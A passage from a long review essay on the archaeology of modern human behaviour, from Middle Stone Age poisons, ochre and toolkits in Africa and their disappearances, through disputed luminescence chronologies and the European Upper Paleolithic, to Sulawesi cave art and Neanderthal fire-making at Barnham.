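The software that compares each compound with the library rated two of the five matches good, one fair and two between poor and fair. Isaksson and colleagues support the weaker matches by finding the same compound on four eighteenth-century arrowheads and in fresh *Boophone* sap. They argue that five matches in ten cannot be a coincidence. But they chose tools with visible residue, so we can infer little from this rate about the other 206 backed pieces in the layer.

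It is also uncertain whether the plant was used as a poison or only as a glue. On the best-preserved tool, the residue lies along the blunted back, where glue would go, and Isaksson and colleagues think the poison was part of the glue. Some Kalahari hunters make arrow glue from a related bulb, although that species is not known to contain buphanidrine. The identification as poison therefore relies partly on historical evidence. European travelers recorded southern African hunters using *Boophone* on arrows, and nobody has documented its sap being used as a glue.

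If the interpretation holds, these hunters had to rely on a delayed effect that they could not see. Recent poisoned arrows do not kill on impact. A small tip stays under the skin while the animal runs on, sometimes for kilometers, and the hunters track it, sometimes for a day or more.

Until this study, the oldest poison that chemists had identified on arrow points was less than 7,000 years old. A new test on tools already in storage extended the known history of poisoned arrows by more than 50,000 years. *Potential biomarkers for southern African hunter-gatherer arrow poisons* mentions another candidate, a bone point from Klasies River that is about 61,000 years old and has a black coating where poison would be applied. The coating's chemical makeup was still unknown when that paper appeared in 2023.

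### Eland protein in the ochre at Klipdrift

At Klipdrift Shelter, 45 kilometers west of Blombos, excavators in 2011–2013 dug through a continuous sheet of ochre powder up to a centimeter thick. Photographs and notes suggest that it was more than a meter long, but nobody recorded its full extent before it was dug away. In *Palaeoproteomic investigation of archaeological sediments associated with ochre use* (2026), Haghighi, Tsutaya and colleagues searched five archived samples of ochre-rich sediment for proteins, which last longer than DNA in warm climates.

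Two samples contained collagen, the main protein in skin and bone. The team identified 171 amino acids in one collagen chain, about a sixth of its length. Three of them occur in that combination only in the common eland, a large antelope. Chemical decay in the protein was almost complete, as expected after 60,000 years. To check whether the collagen could have come from stray bone chips, the researchers examined 15 samples under a microscope. They found bone-like fragments in only four, and none in the layer with the ochre sheet.

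Haghighi and colleagues suggest that people may have mixed an eland product into the ochre or left behind an ochre-covered eland hide that rotted away. They say that one case cannot support a ritual interpretation, even though eland are sacred in the mythology of the San, the region's historic hunter-gatherers. The protein could also have come from everyday butchery, since people ate eland and skinned animals at Klipdrift. All five samples were rich in ochre, so they cannot show whether ordinary sediment from the same floor also contains eland protein.

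The age of 60,000 years is approximate. Delagnes, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) date one of the two layers to 65 ka in *Early Evidence for the Extensive Heat Treatment of Silcrete*. Both figures fit the luminescence dates for this part of the site in *Climate, Environment and Early Human Innovation*, which range from 65.5 ± 4.8 to 59.4 ± 4.6 ka.

### From gradual build-up to regional patchwork

These finds support McBrearty and Brooks's main point, that the behaviors have African roots far older than 50 ka. Their gradual model is less well supported. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the evidence region by region and found neither a threshold at which a complete package of modern behaviors appears nor a steady build-up across the continent. Innovations started at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, with long periods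 of little change between them.

Early dated examples show how the order varied.

| Practice | Northwest Africa | Eastern and central Africa | Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working pigment | within 115–74 ka (El Mnasra) | 320–295 ka (Olorgesailie) | about 164 ka (Pinnacle Point) |
| Shell beads | 142 ka or older (Bizmoune) | about 65 ka (Panga ya Saidi, Kenya) | 77–73 ka (Blombos) |
| Shaped bone tools | about 90 ka (Dar es-Soltan 1) | about 90 ka, disputed (Katanda) | 77–73 ka (Blombos) |

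If one package of practices had grown step by step and spread, the practices should appear in much the same order everywhere. In these examples, beads come before pigment in the northwest and long after it elsewhere. However, each column relies on a handful of sites, and excavation has been very uneven, so a single new cave could reverse the order in any column. The end of both the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort is stronger evidence for a patchwork, because simple accumulation does not predict that practices would stop.

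Scerri and Will attribute the pattern to several interacting causes, chiefly population size and how well populations were connected. They picture early *Homo sapiens* as a set of partly separate populations that took many millennia to reach the critical mass for the "ratchet effect", in which people keep each gain while adding the next. A study published in November 2026 makes it harder to defend a simple version of a popular alternative explanation, climate. The researchers used pollen from two deep-sea cores to reconstruct southern African vegetation from 180 to 30 ka. D'Errico summarizes the result in *Climat, écosystèmes et innovations humaines*, saying that innovations emerged both in stable, humid conditions and in very unstable ones.

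Scerri and Will also conclude that people across the continent had similar mental capacities and expressed them differently. The finds are compatible with this but do not prove it, because a bead from 142 ka shows only that the ability to make one had appeared by then.

Excavated finds are a poor guide to how common a behavior was. Of the more than 8,000 pieces of ochre found at Blombos, 18 are engraved. The site's 67 beads could be the remains of a custom that everyone followed for 4,000 years, or they could come from a few broken strings of beads.

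## Innovations that appeared and then vanished

In southern Africa, several advanced practices lasted some thousands of years and then disappeared from the archaeological record. A mutation that gave people modern minds should have had more lasting effects, as should a steady accumulation of skills.

### Varsche River, 92 to 80 ka

The southern African sequence starts in a dry region near the west coast of South Africa. In *Environmental influences on human innovation and behavioural diversity in southern Africa*, Mackay, Armitage and colleagues report practices at Varsche Rivier 003, a rock shelter 44 kilometers from the Atlantic, that are unknown at sites of the same age in the wetter country to the south. Luminescence and uranium-series dates place these practices between about 92,000 and 80,000 years ago.

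People there chipped ostrich eggshell. The team found 21 pieces with fine flaking, most of it along a curve that would fit a round hole about 24 millimeters across, similar in size to the openings of Holocene ostrich-egg water flasks. Sterelny and Hiscock call the pieces flasks, but Mackay and colleagues say only that they may be, because later flasks have ground openings rather than chipped ones. People also carried limpets and mussels at least 45 kilometers inland.

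Toolmakers at Varsche River used fire on silcrete differently from those at Pinnacle Point, who heated the stone carefully to make it easier to flake. At Varsche River, 62 percent of the silcrete cores were heat-shattered fragments, and toolmakers struck only two or three flakes from a typical one before discarding it. Improving the stone would hardly have been worth the trouble for so few flakes, so they probably used fire to break silcrete quickly into small, angular blocks. None of the six sites within 100 kilometers has anything comparable.

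Both the eggshell work and the systematic shattering disappear from the record around 80 ka, before the Still Bay began. People could have gone on making eggshell flasks without excavators detecting them, because flask fragments are rare even in large recent collections, a ground rim is harder to spot than a chipped one, and eggshell surfaces at the site are poorly preserved. The change in stoneworking is harder to attribute to missing evidence, because stone survives and the layers above contain thousands of flaked pieces.

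### The Still Bay, the Howiesons Poort and what followed

The Still Bay's leaf-shaped points, worked on both faces, were probably spear tips. The makers heated the stone and finished the points by pressing off small flakes instead of striking them off. In the Howiesons Poort, toolmakers produced many blades and backed tools, which they fixed to shafts to make weapons. People also engraved ostrich-eggshell flasks, a tradition that extended over 600 kilometers from the southern Cape coast to the deserts of southern Namibia.

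The industries that followed look plainer. At Sibudu, according to *Identifying animal taxa used to manufacture bone tools* (2018), standardized toolmaking gave way to quicker, more improvised methods. Over the same period people laid more bedding and did more to maintain the site, which suggests longer stays. De la Peña and Wadley (2017), in *Technological variability at Sibudu Cave*, compared the last Howiesons Poort layer with those just above it. They found that methods central to the Howiesons Poort continued but became rare, while some uncommon methods became common.

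Toolmaking kept changing after that. Conard and Will (2015), in *Examining the Causes and Consequences of Short-Term Behavioral Change*, studied 11 successive sets of tools from Sibudu, all about 58,000 years old, and found considerable changes over short periods.

| Practice | When it ended or declined | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| Chipped ostrich eggshell | about 80 ka | Ground flasks in the Howiesons Poort and the Later Stone Age |
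| Heat-shattered cores | about 80 ka | None known from other Middle Stone Age sites |
| Still Bay points | end of the Still Bay | Other kinds of stone point after the Howiesons Poort |
| Engraved eggshell flasks | end of the Howiesons Poort | Flasks again in the Later Stone Age |
| Backed tools | end of the Howiesons Poort | Backed tools again in the Later Stone Age |
| Prepared cores and hafting | continued | – |

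### The dating dispute at Diepkloof

Estimates of how sudden these changes were depend on the dates. In *Ages for the Middle Stone Age of Southern Africa*, Jacobs, Roberts and colleagues (2008) tried to remove the differences between laboratories that had blurred earlier results by having one person measure all 54 sediment samples, from nine sites, on a single instrument. They dated the Still Bay to 71.9 to 71.0 ka and the Howiesons Poort to 64.8 to 59.5 ka, with a gap of about 6,700 years (95 percent range 2,700 to 9,300). The dates showed no regional pattern, although the sites ranged from the coast to the highlands of Lesotho.

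Only four samples came from the Still Bay itself. Jacobs and Hayes used further dates from Blombos and again got a best estimate of 900 years for how long it lasted, but they could not rule out 6,600 years. Other researchers commonly date it to about 77,000–73,000 years ago.

In *OSL and TL dating of the Middle Stone Age sequence at Diepkloof*, Tribolo, Mercier and Douville (2013) reached very different results for one of the nine sites, a rock shelter in western South Africa. They dated both heated stones and sediment, and the two sets of ages agreed. They dated the Still Bay to 109 ± 10 ka, the early Howiesons Poort to about the same age, and the late Howiesons Poort to 52 ± 5 ka. By these dates, the Howiesons Poort lasted roughly 50,000 years at Diepkloof, longer than the entire Upper Paleolithic, although a different industry interrupted it.

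The dispute involves both the total radiation dose and the yearly dose. Tribolo and colleagues suspect that the 2008 team underestimated the total dose. Jacobs and Roberts (2015), in *An improved single grain OSL chronology for the sedimentary deposits from Diepkloof*, remeasured the total dose under varied conditions and got stable results. They identified the amount of potassium in the sediment as critical, because potassium's radioactivity supplies part of the yearly dose, so a higher potassium estimate gives a younger age. They stood by their own ages but could not explain why the others would be wrong, and advised against basing a regional account on either set.

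In *Single-grain OSL chronologies for the Still Bay and Howieson's Poort industries*, Jacobs and Roberts (2017) ran their statistical model under three sets of assumptions. Their earlier conclusions about the timing of the two industries and the probable gap between them held under two of the three.

If the short chronology is right, people across a subcontinent adopted and abandoned whole toolkits within a few thousand years, probably because of something that affected the entire region. The long chronology implies that some groups used these methods tens of thousands of years before others, so there was no single burst to explain. But the end of the Howiesons Poort is equally puzzling whether it lasted 5,000 years or 50,000.

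Newer dates from Pinnacle Point 5–6, a rock shelter on the south coast, fit neither version neatly. *A high-resolution chronology for the archaeological deposits at Pinnacle Point 5–6* (Jacobs, Karkanas and colleagues, 2025) combines 169 luminescence ages for layers from about 110 to 50 ka. One layer contains volcanic glass from the Toba eruption in Sumatra, which argon dating puts at 73.9 ka. The luminescence ages agree with that date within error. Very small stone tools first appear at about 74–73 ka. Backed pieces recur from about 72 to 60 ka, despite breaks in occupation, so some fall inside the gap proposed in 2008. O'Driscoll, Boyd and colleagues (2023) date a Howiesons Poort layer at another shelter, Klipfonteinrand 1, to about 69 ka, which is also inside that gap.

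These results weaken the case for a long break between the two industries, but they don't support an early start for the Howiesons Poort across the region. The older layers at Pinnacle Point contain points and notched tools, and small-tool technology first appears there much later. If Tribolo and colleagues are right, people at Diepkloof were making Howiesons Poort tools about 30,000 years before anyone at Pinnacle Point made comparable ones.

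### Did climate drive the changes?

One common explanation is that unstable climates pushed people to invent new tools to get through hard times. *Development of Middle Stone Age innovation linked to rapid climate change* (Ziegler 2013) made this connection using a sediment core from off South Africa. The 2008 dating team had found no such match between its ages and temperature records from Antarctic ice. The Howiesons Poort fell in a warming period, but so did later occupations without its tools. But Antarctic ice is an uncertain guide to conditions in southern Africa, and the team had no continuous local record covering the whole region.

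The marine pollen study described earlier comes closer to supplying one. In *Climatic variability, vegetation dynamics, and cultural innovation in Southern Africa*, García-Morato, Sánchez-Goñi and colleagues used two cores, one from the eastern side of the subcontinent and one from the western, with pollen that the Limpopo and Orange rivers had carried from much of the interior. Both cores showed cooler, wetter conditions with more forest in glacial periods, and drier conditions in the warm periods between them. The Still Bay emerged in a humid, productive phase. The Howiesons Poort, which the team dates to about 68–64 ka, appeared when the climate was unstable and habitats were breaking up.

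García-Morato and colleagues conclude that climate alone did not drive the changes. In the University of Bergen's *Early human innovation*, their co-author d'Errico adds that there is little evidence of major change during long periods of good conditions. He suggests that people in the Still Bay lived close together and learned from their neighbors, while people in the Howiesons Poort traveled more and kept up distant contacts to cope with uncertainty.

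The pollen is good evidence against a single climatic trigger if the short chronology is roughly right, since a Still Bay at 109 ka would belong to a different climatic phase. D'Errico's social explanation is less secure. It attributes one burst of innovation to settled local life and the other to wide travel, so it could fit almost any climate record, and two cases are too few to test it.

Climate may have mattered more locally. The practices at Varsche River coincided with weaker winds and more summer rain, and they ended as winter rain became dominant. Mackay and colleagues think living in such a dry place called for different techniques. That is plausible, but it rests on one match between climate and practices at one site.

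### Forgetting skills or giving them up

A small or isolated group can lose a skill if its few experts die before teaching it. Geneticists usually measure population by "effective size", the size of an idealized population that would show the same amount of random genetic change. This is usually well below the number of people alive. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026) predicts that the effective size in southern Africa rose from 95 ka to a peak around 80 ka. The early engravings at Blombos fit this timing, but the Varsche River practices ended near the peak and the Howiesons Poort came well after it.

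DNA evidence also counts against the idea that southern Africans were always too few to keep complex skills. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025) estimates that their effective population size stayed large for several hundred thousand years and reached about 30,000 around 200 ka. However, such estimates are smoothed across long periods and could miss a local collapse lasting a few thousand years.

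Isolation is a possible cause separate from population size, because even a large population can consist of groups that rarely meet. Toolmakers at Varsche River worked differently from their neighbors before 80 ka but much like them after 71 ka. If similar tools are a sign of contact, people there innovated while fairly isolated. Isolation fits the end of the Howiesons Poort better, since some archaeologists think knowledge was shared more locally afterward.

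At Sibudu, the old toolmaking methods continued at a low level in the layers above the Howiesons Poort, which suggests that people there had not simply forgotten them. De la Peña and Wadley propose that people had begun to move around less. Toolmakers who stay near a source of stone have less reason to make standardized parts in advance.

Hunting may have changed too. *Multi-scalar Analysis of a Southern African Assemblage* (2025) cites work showing that backed microliths suited long-range weapons, such as arrows and light javelins, while the stone points that followed suited shorter-range spears. People at Sibudu were also hunting larger animals by then. Small bone points became more common at some other sites, so hunters may have kept their bows and changed their arrow tips.

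This kind of switching continued in the Later Stone Age. *Climatic controls on Later Stone Age human adaptation in Africa's southern Cape* reports that people made very small stone tools episodically and that stone technology followed changes in climate. Few researchers would conclude from a break in production that Later Stone Age people had lost mental ability. This weakens one possible argument for a late brain change, that earlier innovations were short-lived because their makers were not yet fully modern.

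Practical choices explain the end of a weapon better than the end of engraved flasks, since engraving does not make a flask work better. People may have switched to materials that rot, or the custom may have died out for social reasons that left no trace.

Sometimes a practice disappears from a site because the people left. Jacobs, Wintle and Duller (2008), in *New ages for the post-Howiesons Poort, late and final Middle Stone Age*, found that people occupied Sibudu in wet periods, when the nearby river ran, and left in dry ones. Nobody knows where they went, and a practice that stops at Sibudu may have continued elsewhere.

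*Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* (2020) treats all these explanations as possible and suggests that several causes probably acted together or in turn. The Howiesons Poort changed in different ways at different sites, which makes a single cause for its end less likely.

### Panga ya Saidi

Panga ya Saidi, a cave 15 kilometers from the Kenyan coast, is a useful contrast because its surroundings changed much less. *78,000-year-old record of Middle and Later Stone Age innovation* (Shipton, Roberts and colleagues, 2018) reports the excavation of 19 layers spanning 78,000 years. Animal teeth, snail shells and microscopic plant remains show that the area remained a mixture of tropical forest and grassland.

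The main change at Panga ya Saidi, a shift to smaller stone tools, lasted. Before 73 ka, people made large flakes, mostly from limestone. After a period with few or no visitors, the tools from about 67 ka onward are much smaller and mostly quartz and chert. The change in material does not explain the smaller size, because quartz and chert tools also became smaller. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal* (2026) reports that small tools persisted through 15 later layers, even as people changed how they struck them.

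Other practices came and went. Backed crescents occur alongside prepared cores at about 51–48 ka and again after 14 ka. The earliest bead dates to 67–63 ka, but 70 of the 88 ostrich-eggshell beads come from a single layer dated to about 25 ka. Shipton and colleagues see no sudden arrival of a complete package of innovations. They suggest that growing populations drove the long-term changes, since signs of human activity in the cave generally increase after 67 ka.

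These practices came and went in a fairly stable setting, so large swings in climate were not necessary for people to abandon them. The evidence that the population grew is weaker, because heavier use of one cave can also mean that the same people visited more often. The evidence from the cave also cannot establish whether local people adopted small tools or newcomers brought them, because the change came after a break of up to 6,000 years in regular occupation.

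The stone tools are the most reliable part of the record because there are more than 30,000 pieces. Excavators found only eight pieces of worked bone in the whole sequence, so most layers would contain none even if people had made bone tools throughout.

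## Europe and Asia after 50,000 years ago

The practices on the trait lists appear sporadically in Africa over more than 200,000 years, but many of them appear in Europe within a few thousand years, directly above layers left by Neanderthals. Archaeologists knew the European sequence long before they knew the African one, so a sudden start seemed normal for modern behavior.

### From Neanderthal layers to the Aurignacian

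In a typical western European cave, the Neanderthal layers contain mostly stone flakes and very few shaped bone tools. Layers from the Aurignacian, Europe's best-known early Upper Paleolithic technocomplex, lie higher up. The Aurignacian began about 43,000 years ago. Its makers struck long blades and tiny bladelets, and carved bone, antler and ivory into points. They also wore pierced animal teeth, seashells and beads of ivory and soft stone.

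In *Archaeology and the Origins of Modern Humans*, the archaeologist Paul Mellars (2002) lists a dozen such changes and dates them to 43,000 to 35,000 radiocarbon years ago, or roughly 45,000 to 40,000 calendar years ago. Some of the shells came from several hundred kilometers away.

Archaeologists have found art and musical instruments in three caves in southwestern Germany. They found animals carved from mammoth ivory at Vogelherd, an ivory figure of a man with an animal's head at Hohlenstein-Stadel, and flutes made from bird bones at Geissenklösterle. These finds are between about 42,000 and 35,000 years old. The oldest animal drawings in Chauvet Cave, in southeastern France, are about 36,000 years old.

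### The case for a revolution

In an earlier paper, *The Emergence of Biologically Modern Populations in Europe*, Mellars (1996) based the case for a "revolution" on how many parts of life changed together and how much faster they changed. Neanderthal technology had changed little in about 200,000 years, but Upper Paleolithic toolkits changed every 3,000 to 5,000 years or faster. Mellars thought that such a large increase in the use of symbols almost certainly required more complex language. But he treated innate intelligence as a separate question, and argued that larger populations could explain much of the social change.

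Bar-Yosef (2007), in *The Archaeological Framework of the Upper Paleolithic Revolution*, put more emphasis on the speed of the change, estimating that the switch from the last Middle Paleolithic toolkits to the first Upper Paleolithic ones took about 1,000 to 2,000 years across northeastern Africa and most of Eurasia. Radiocarbon years do not match calendar years in this period, so dates that look 5,000 years apart may be only 1,000 to 2,000 years apart.

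He compared it with the beginnings of farming and industry, when new technology arose in a "core area" and then spread. He suspected the core lay in eastern Africa or the Nile Valley. Because the evidence there is thin, he relied on the Levant, the lands along the eastern Mediterranean, where the earliest Upper Paleolithic sites are roughly 43,000 to 50,000 years old. He admitted those dates were "not well verified".

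The comparison weakens the European evidence for a sudden origin, because a technology that spreads from a core area arrives abruptly everywhere else, even if it took 100,000 years to develop in the core. Bar-Yosef also accepted that southern Africa, which has a better record than eastern Africa, shows no sudden change.

### Arrival instead of invention

An archaeologist digging beside Sydney Harbour might find stone tools in one layer and iron nails, glass and sheep bones in the layer above. The boundary would show roughly when British ships arrived. It would not show when people first smelted iron, and it would be a mistake to treat it as evidence that people's brains had changed in 1788.

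According to the replacement argument, people who already made blades and beads moved into Neanderthal territory, so the change in Europe's archaeological record dates their arrival. Mellars largely agreed, and thought it highly improbable that Neanderthals had invented the whole Upper Paleolithic way of life just as another population was spreading across Europe. He also conceded in 1996 that a study limited to Europe "neatly side-stepped" how, where and why the new behavior first evolved.

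The Bohunician, an early Upper Paleolithic stone tool industry of central Europe, has no technical roots in the local Middle Paleolithic, according to Bar-Yosef, but resembles finds from Bulgaria and Israel. Toolmakers learn their methods from other people, so a complete break in method suggests that a different population made the tools. It does not prove this, because local people could have learned the new methods from outsiders.

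Genomes are a better test because they can identify the people. Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria has *Homo sapiens* remains from layers of the Initial Upper Paleolithic, the earliest stage of the period. *Curated character of the Initial Upper Palaeolithic lithic artefact assemblages* dates this occupation to between about 46,000 and 43,000 years ago. A newer model estimates it lasted either 1,710 or 770 years. The toolmakers struck long, sturdy blades with a hard hammer. Excavators also found pendants made from cave bear teeth.

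The people of Bacho Kiro were not the ancestors of most later Europeans. According to *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry*, related groups contributed to later populations in Asia but eventually disappeared from western Eurasia. However, *A 23,000-year-old southern Iberian individual links human groups* reports that traces of early Upper Paleolithic ancestry survived in a person who lived in Belgium 35,000 years ago and another who lived in southern Spain 23,000 years ago.

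Another early group seems to have left no descendants. In *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (2024), Sümer, Rougier and colleagues studied bones about 45,000 years old from a cave at Ranis in Germany and identified six people, including a mother and her young daughter. They also sequenced more DNA from a woman's skull found 230 kilometers away at Zlatý kůň in Czechia. She was related to two of the Ranis people about as closely as a second cousin would be.

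This group was very small, with an effective population of around 300 over the previous 50 generations, judging from long stretches of identical DNA inherited from both parents. DNA shared between two of the individuals gives a separate estimate of about 160 over the previous 15 generations. *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* had already found no sign that the Zlatý kůň woman's people contributed to later Europeans or Asians. A later study reported a possible trace in two Crimeans from 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but Sümer and colleagues could not reproduce it with better genomes.

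Sümer and colleagues also dated the interbreeding that gave everyone outside Africa some Neanderthal DNA. Each generation breaks inherited DNA into shorter pieces, so long Neanderthal segments mean a recent Neanderthal ancestor. The segments at Ranis and Zlatý kůň imply a gap of 56 to 98 generations. At 29 years per generation, that is about 1,600 to 2,800 years. Adding it to the radiocarbon date of one Ranis man gives an age for the interbreeding:

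43,400 to 46,580 years + about 1,600 to 2,800 years = about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago

Living non-Africans share this episode, so their ancestors must still have belonged to one connected population at that time. *Homo sapiens* outside Africa before about 50,000 years ago therefore belonged to other populations.

*Homo sapiens* may have lived at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in the Rhône valley of France, about 54,000 years ago. In 2022 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues attributed a layer of that age, which contains small stone points, to the species. Neanderthal layers lie both below and above it. The attribution depends on the shape of one child's tooth, and other researchers dispute it. If the attribution is correct, a group of *Homo sapiens* reached western Europe about 8,000 years before the occupation of Bacho Kiro, and Neanderthals later reoccupied the shelter.

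Neanderthal DNA also counts against the old idea that Europe's Neanderthals evolved into the modern humans who succeeded them. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports ten Neanderthal genomes from about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. None has recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry, though the two populations overlapped and sometimes interbred.

The evidence for replacement is strong, but the oldest genomes, which belong to some of Europe's first *Homo sapiens*, don't show who first carved ivory or played flutes there. The early carvings and flutes are associated with Aurignacian tools. Among the sites with human genomes from before 40,000 years ago, only Bacho Kiro and Ranis link the people to a particular toolkit, and neither toolkit is Aurignacian.

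### Why the art came later

Replacement explains the blades, bone points and ornaments well, because all three are older in Africa. It does not explain the figurines and flutes, which appear at least 4,000 years after people reached Bacho Kiro, or the drawings at Chauvet, which were made about 10,000 years after the first arrivals.

| Evidence in Europe | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Disputed *Homo sapiens* layer at Grotte Mandrin | 54 ka |
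| Blades and pendants at Bacho Kiro | 46–43 ka |
| *Homo sapiens* at Ranis | 45 ka |
| Ivory figures and flutes in Germany | 42–35 ka |
| First drawings at Chauvet | 36 ka |

A second wave of migrants could have brought the art with them. Mellars, who had long linked the spread of *Homo sapiens* in Europe with the Aurignacian, wrote in *Archeology and the Dispersal of Modern Humans in Europe* (2006) that such a movement must have brought new technology from outside. But nobody has found older ivory figures or bone flutes in the Levant or Africa. Bar-Yosef thought that the classic Aurignacian developed inside Europe, from industries such as the one at Bacho Kiro, and later spread east to the Levant. The Bacho Kiro genome paper casts doubt on that site's industry as an ancestor, reporting no clear technical connection with the Aurignacian apart from a common focus on blades.

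People seem to have begun carving ivory figures some time after *Homo sapiens* settled in Europe. A late mutation is a poor explanation for this delay, because the ancestors of living Africans and East Asians had already separated, and the descendants of both groups also make figurines. A few hundred people in a new region may have been occupied with other tasks, or may have carved wood that rotted.

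Most Upper Paleolithic cave painting is in southwestern France and northern Spain, although other regions also have suitable limestone caves. Bar-Yosef suggested that people at the crowded western edge of the continent painted in response to pressure from newcomers, though this is a guess. People in the Levant made Upper Paleolithic tools earlier than people in France but left no comparable paintings, and few archaeologists would call them less capable.

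### Sulawesi

The oldest known cave art is in Indonesia, roughly 12,000 kilometers from Chauvet. In 2026 Griffith University announced that a faint hand stencil in Liang Metanduno, a cave on the island of Muna, off Sulawesi, is at least 67,800 years old. Someone altered the stencil to narrow the fingers, which makes the hand look like a claw. A nearby stencil is about 60,900 years old, according to Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia*.

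The team used uranium-series dating on mineral crusts that had grown over the pigment. If water had washed uranium out of a crust and left the thorium behind, the crust would look too old. The team checked for this by measuring thin layers through each crust, as the paleoanthropologist John Hawks explains in *Rock art may be far older than modern humans in Sulawesi*. Water seeping in from outside should have affected the outer layers most, making them appear older than the inner ones. The team found no such reversal.

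The artist's species is much less certain than the date. The team credits *Homo sapiens*, partly because the art resembles later stencils in the region. The archaeologist Chris Clarkson, who was not involved, agreed in Live Science's *World's oldest known rock art predates modern humans' entrance into Europe*. Hawks thinks Denisovans are just as likely. At Leang Bulu Bettue, another site on Sulawesi, people made stone tools in the same way from more than 130,000 years ago until 40,000 years ago. If *Homo sapiens* arrived before 67,800 years ago, they left no sign of it in the tools there for nearly 28,000 years.

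Sulawesi also has the oldest known picture of a scene. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* describes a painting at Leang Karampuang of human-like figures with a pig. The researchers used a laser to sample the crust more precisely than before. The same technique raised the minimum age of a hunting scene in another cave from 43,900 to about 48,000 years.

The Karampuang scene is at least 9,000 years older than the German ivories, so the earliest known representational art is not from Europe. The older stencil is a problem for the revolution model whoever made it. If *Homo sapiens* made it, people were making cave art long before Europe's supposed revolution, and if a Denisovan did, a hand stencil doesn't prove that its maker had a uniquely modern mind.

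### The first Australians

Australia was never joined to Asia, even when ice-age seas were at their lowest, so its first settlers had to cross open water. Archaeologists disagree about whether they arrived about 50,000 years ago (the short chronology) or at least 65,000 years ago (the long chronology).

The long chronology depends heavily on Madjedbebe, a rock shelter in northern Australia, where Clarkson's team used luminescence to date the sand around the lowest dense group of artifacts. Critics say the artifacts could have sunk through the sand into older layers. Adhi Agus Oktaviana, who led the Sulawesi study, says the new stencil "strongly supports" settlement of Australia by 65,000 years ago, but this overstates the case. The stencil shows that somebody was on a possible route there, but toolmakers had already lived on Sulawesi for tens of thousands of years.

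Aboriginal Australians inherited Neanderthal DNA from the same episode of interbreeding as other non-Africans. Using the Ranis genomes, Sümer and colleagues date that episode to no more than about 49,000 years ago. If that date is right, any people living in Australia 65,000 years ago cannot have been the main ancestors of Aboriginal Australians today. They would have been an earlier population that died out or contributed very little DNA. Even the short chronology leaves little time for people to reach Australia after the interbreeding.

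The crossing to Australia is impressive whichever date is correct. Mellars noted that early Australian stone tools looked Middle Paleolithic, so people could build seagoing craft without an Upper Paleolithic toolkit. Blades are also a poor measure of ability in East Asia. Many toolmakers there continued to make flake tools, and blades became established in northern China only around 25,000 to 20,000 years ago.

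### What is left of the revolution

*Redating the social revolution* (2002) argues that the supposedly new traits were already present in the Middle Paleolithic, and that Middle Paleolithic people were no less modern than their successors. Mellars accepted some early examples, including burials from around 100,000 years ago at Skhul and Qafzeh in Israel, where people placed deer antlers and a boar's jaw beside the dead. Such finds suggest that symbolic behavior did not originate in the Upper Paleolithic, but they are rare.

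Ornaments did become more common in the Upper Paleolithic. The Middle Paleolithic lasted far longer, so Bar-Yosef made the comparison fairer by using only the 30,000 years before the Upper Paleolithic. Ornaments were very scarce in that period but appear in most early Upper Paleolithic assemblages. Mellars also found sharp increases in the number of occupied sites in southwestern France, northern Spain and parts of central and eastern Europe. Younger sites survive better, which must account for some of the increase. But bones and shells from the preceding Neanderthal layers often survive well enough that excavators would notice if people had regularly carved or pierced them.

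People also kept making ornaments somewhere in Europe until the end of the ice age, even though whole populations disappeared, including the people of Ranis and most of those related to Bacho Kiro. In southern Africa, by contrast, people stopped making the beads of the Still Bay and the engraved flasks of the Howiesons Poort for thousands of years.

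## Neanderthals and Denisovans as a comparison

Neanderthals and Denisovans split from our lineage more than half a million years ago, so comparing them with us helps test when the abilities behind "modern" behavior arose. If Neanderthals did the same things as *Homo sapiens*, both may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor, each may have evolved it separately, or one group may have learned the practices from the other.

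Dates can often rule out contact, because Neanderthals could not have copied people who had not yet arrived. It is harder to tell inheritance from separate evolution. An inherited ability should leave early traces in both lineages and in Denisovans, while an ability that evolved twice should be missing from the early members of each lineage. But little besides stone and bone survives from 500,000 years ago, so a lack of traces is weak evidence that an ability was missing. Two populations with the same inherited ability could also have invented beads independently, as people in China and Central America did with farming.

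Contact with modern humans would weaken the case that Neanderthals invented ornaments such as pendants more than the case that they were able to make them. Neanderthals who learned to make pendants from modern humans would still have had the ability, though the pendants may not have meant the same thing to both groups.

| Neanderthal find | Age | *Homo sapiens* in western Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-making at Barnham, England | 400 ka | None known |
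| Stalagmite rings at Bruniquel, France | 176 ka | None known |
| Shells and pigment at Cueva de los Aviones, Spain | 120–115 ka | None known |
| Red markings in three Spanish caves | 65 ka or older, disputed | None known |
| Cord at Abri du Maras, France | 52–41 ka | Possibly, at Grotte Mandrin |
| Châtelperronian ornaments, France | 45–42 ka | Already elsewhere in Europe |

### Fire at Barnham and rings at Bruniquel

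At Barnham, a team led by the British Museum found a patch of baked clay, hand axes cracked by intense heat and two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. The Associated Press' *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought, study finds* (2025) puts the finds at about 400,000 years old. The oldest confirmed evidence of fire-making until then, from Neanderthal sites in northern France, was about 50,000 years old. People lit fires at Barnham repeatedly over several generations, according to Zimmer (2025) in the New York Times. Lightning could have baked the clay but does not explain the pyrite, which the team thinks people brought to the site to make fire (Nature Asia, 2025).

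Barnham has no human fossils, so the attribution to early Neanderthals relies on bones of similar age from elsewhere in Europe. The 350,000-year gap before the French evidence could mean people lost the skill, but it could also reflect preservation bias. Pyrite breaks down in humid air, according to *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis*, so most fire-making kits have probably disintegrated.

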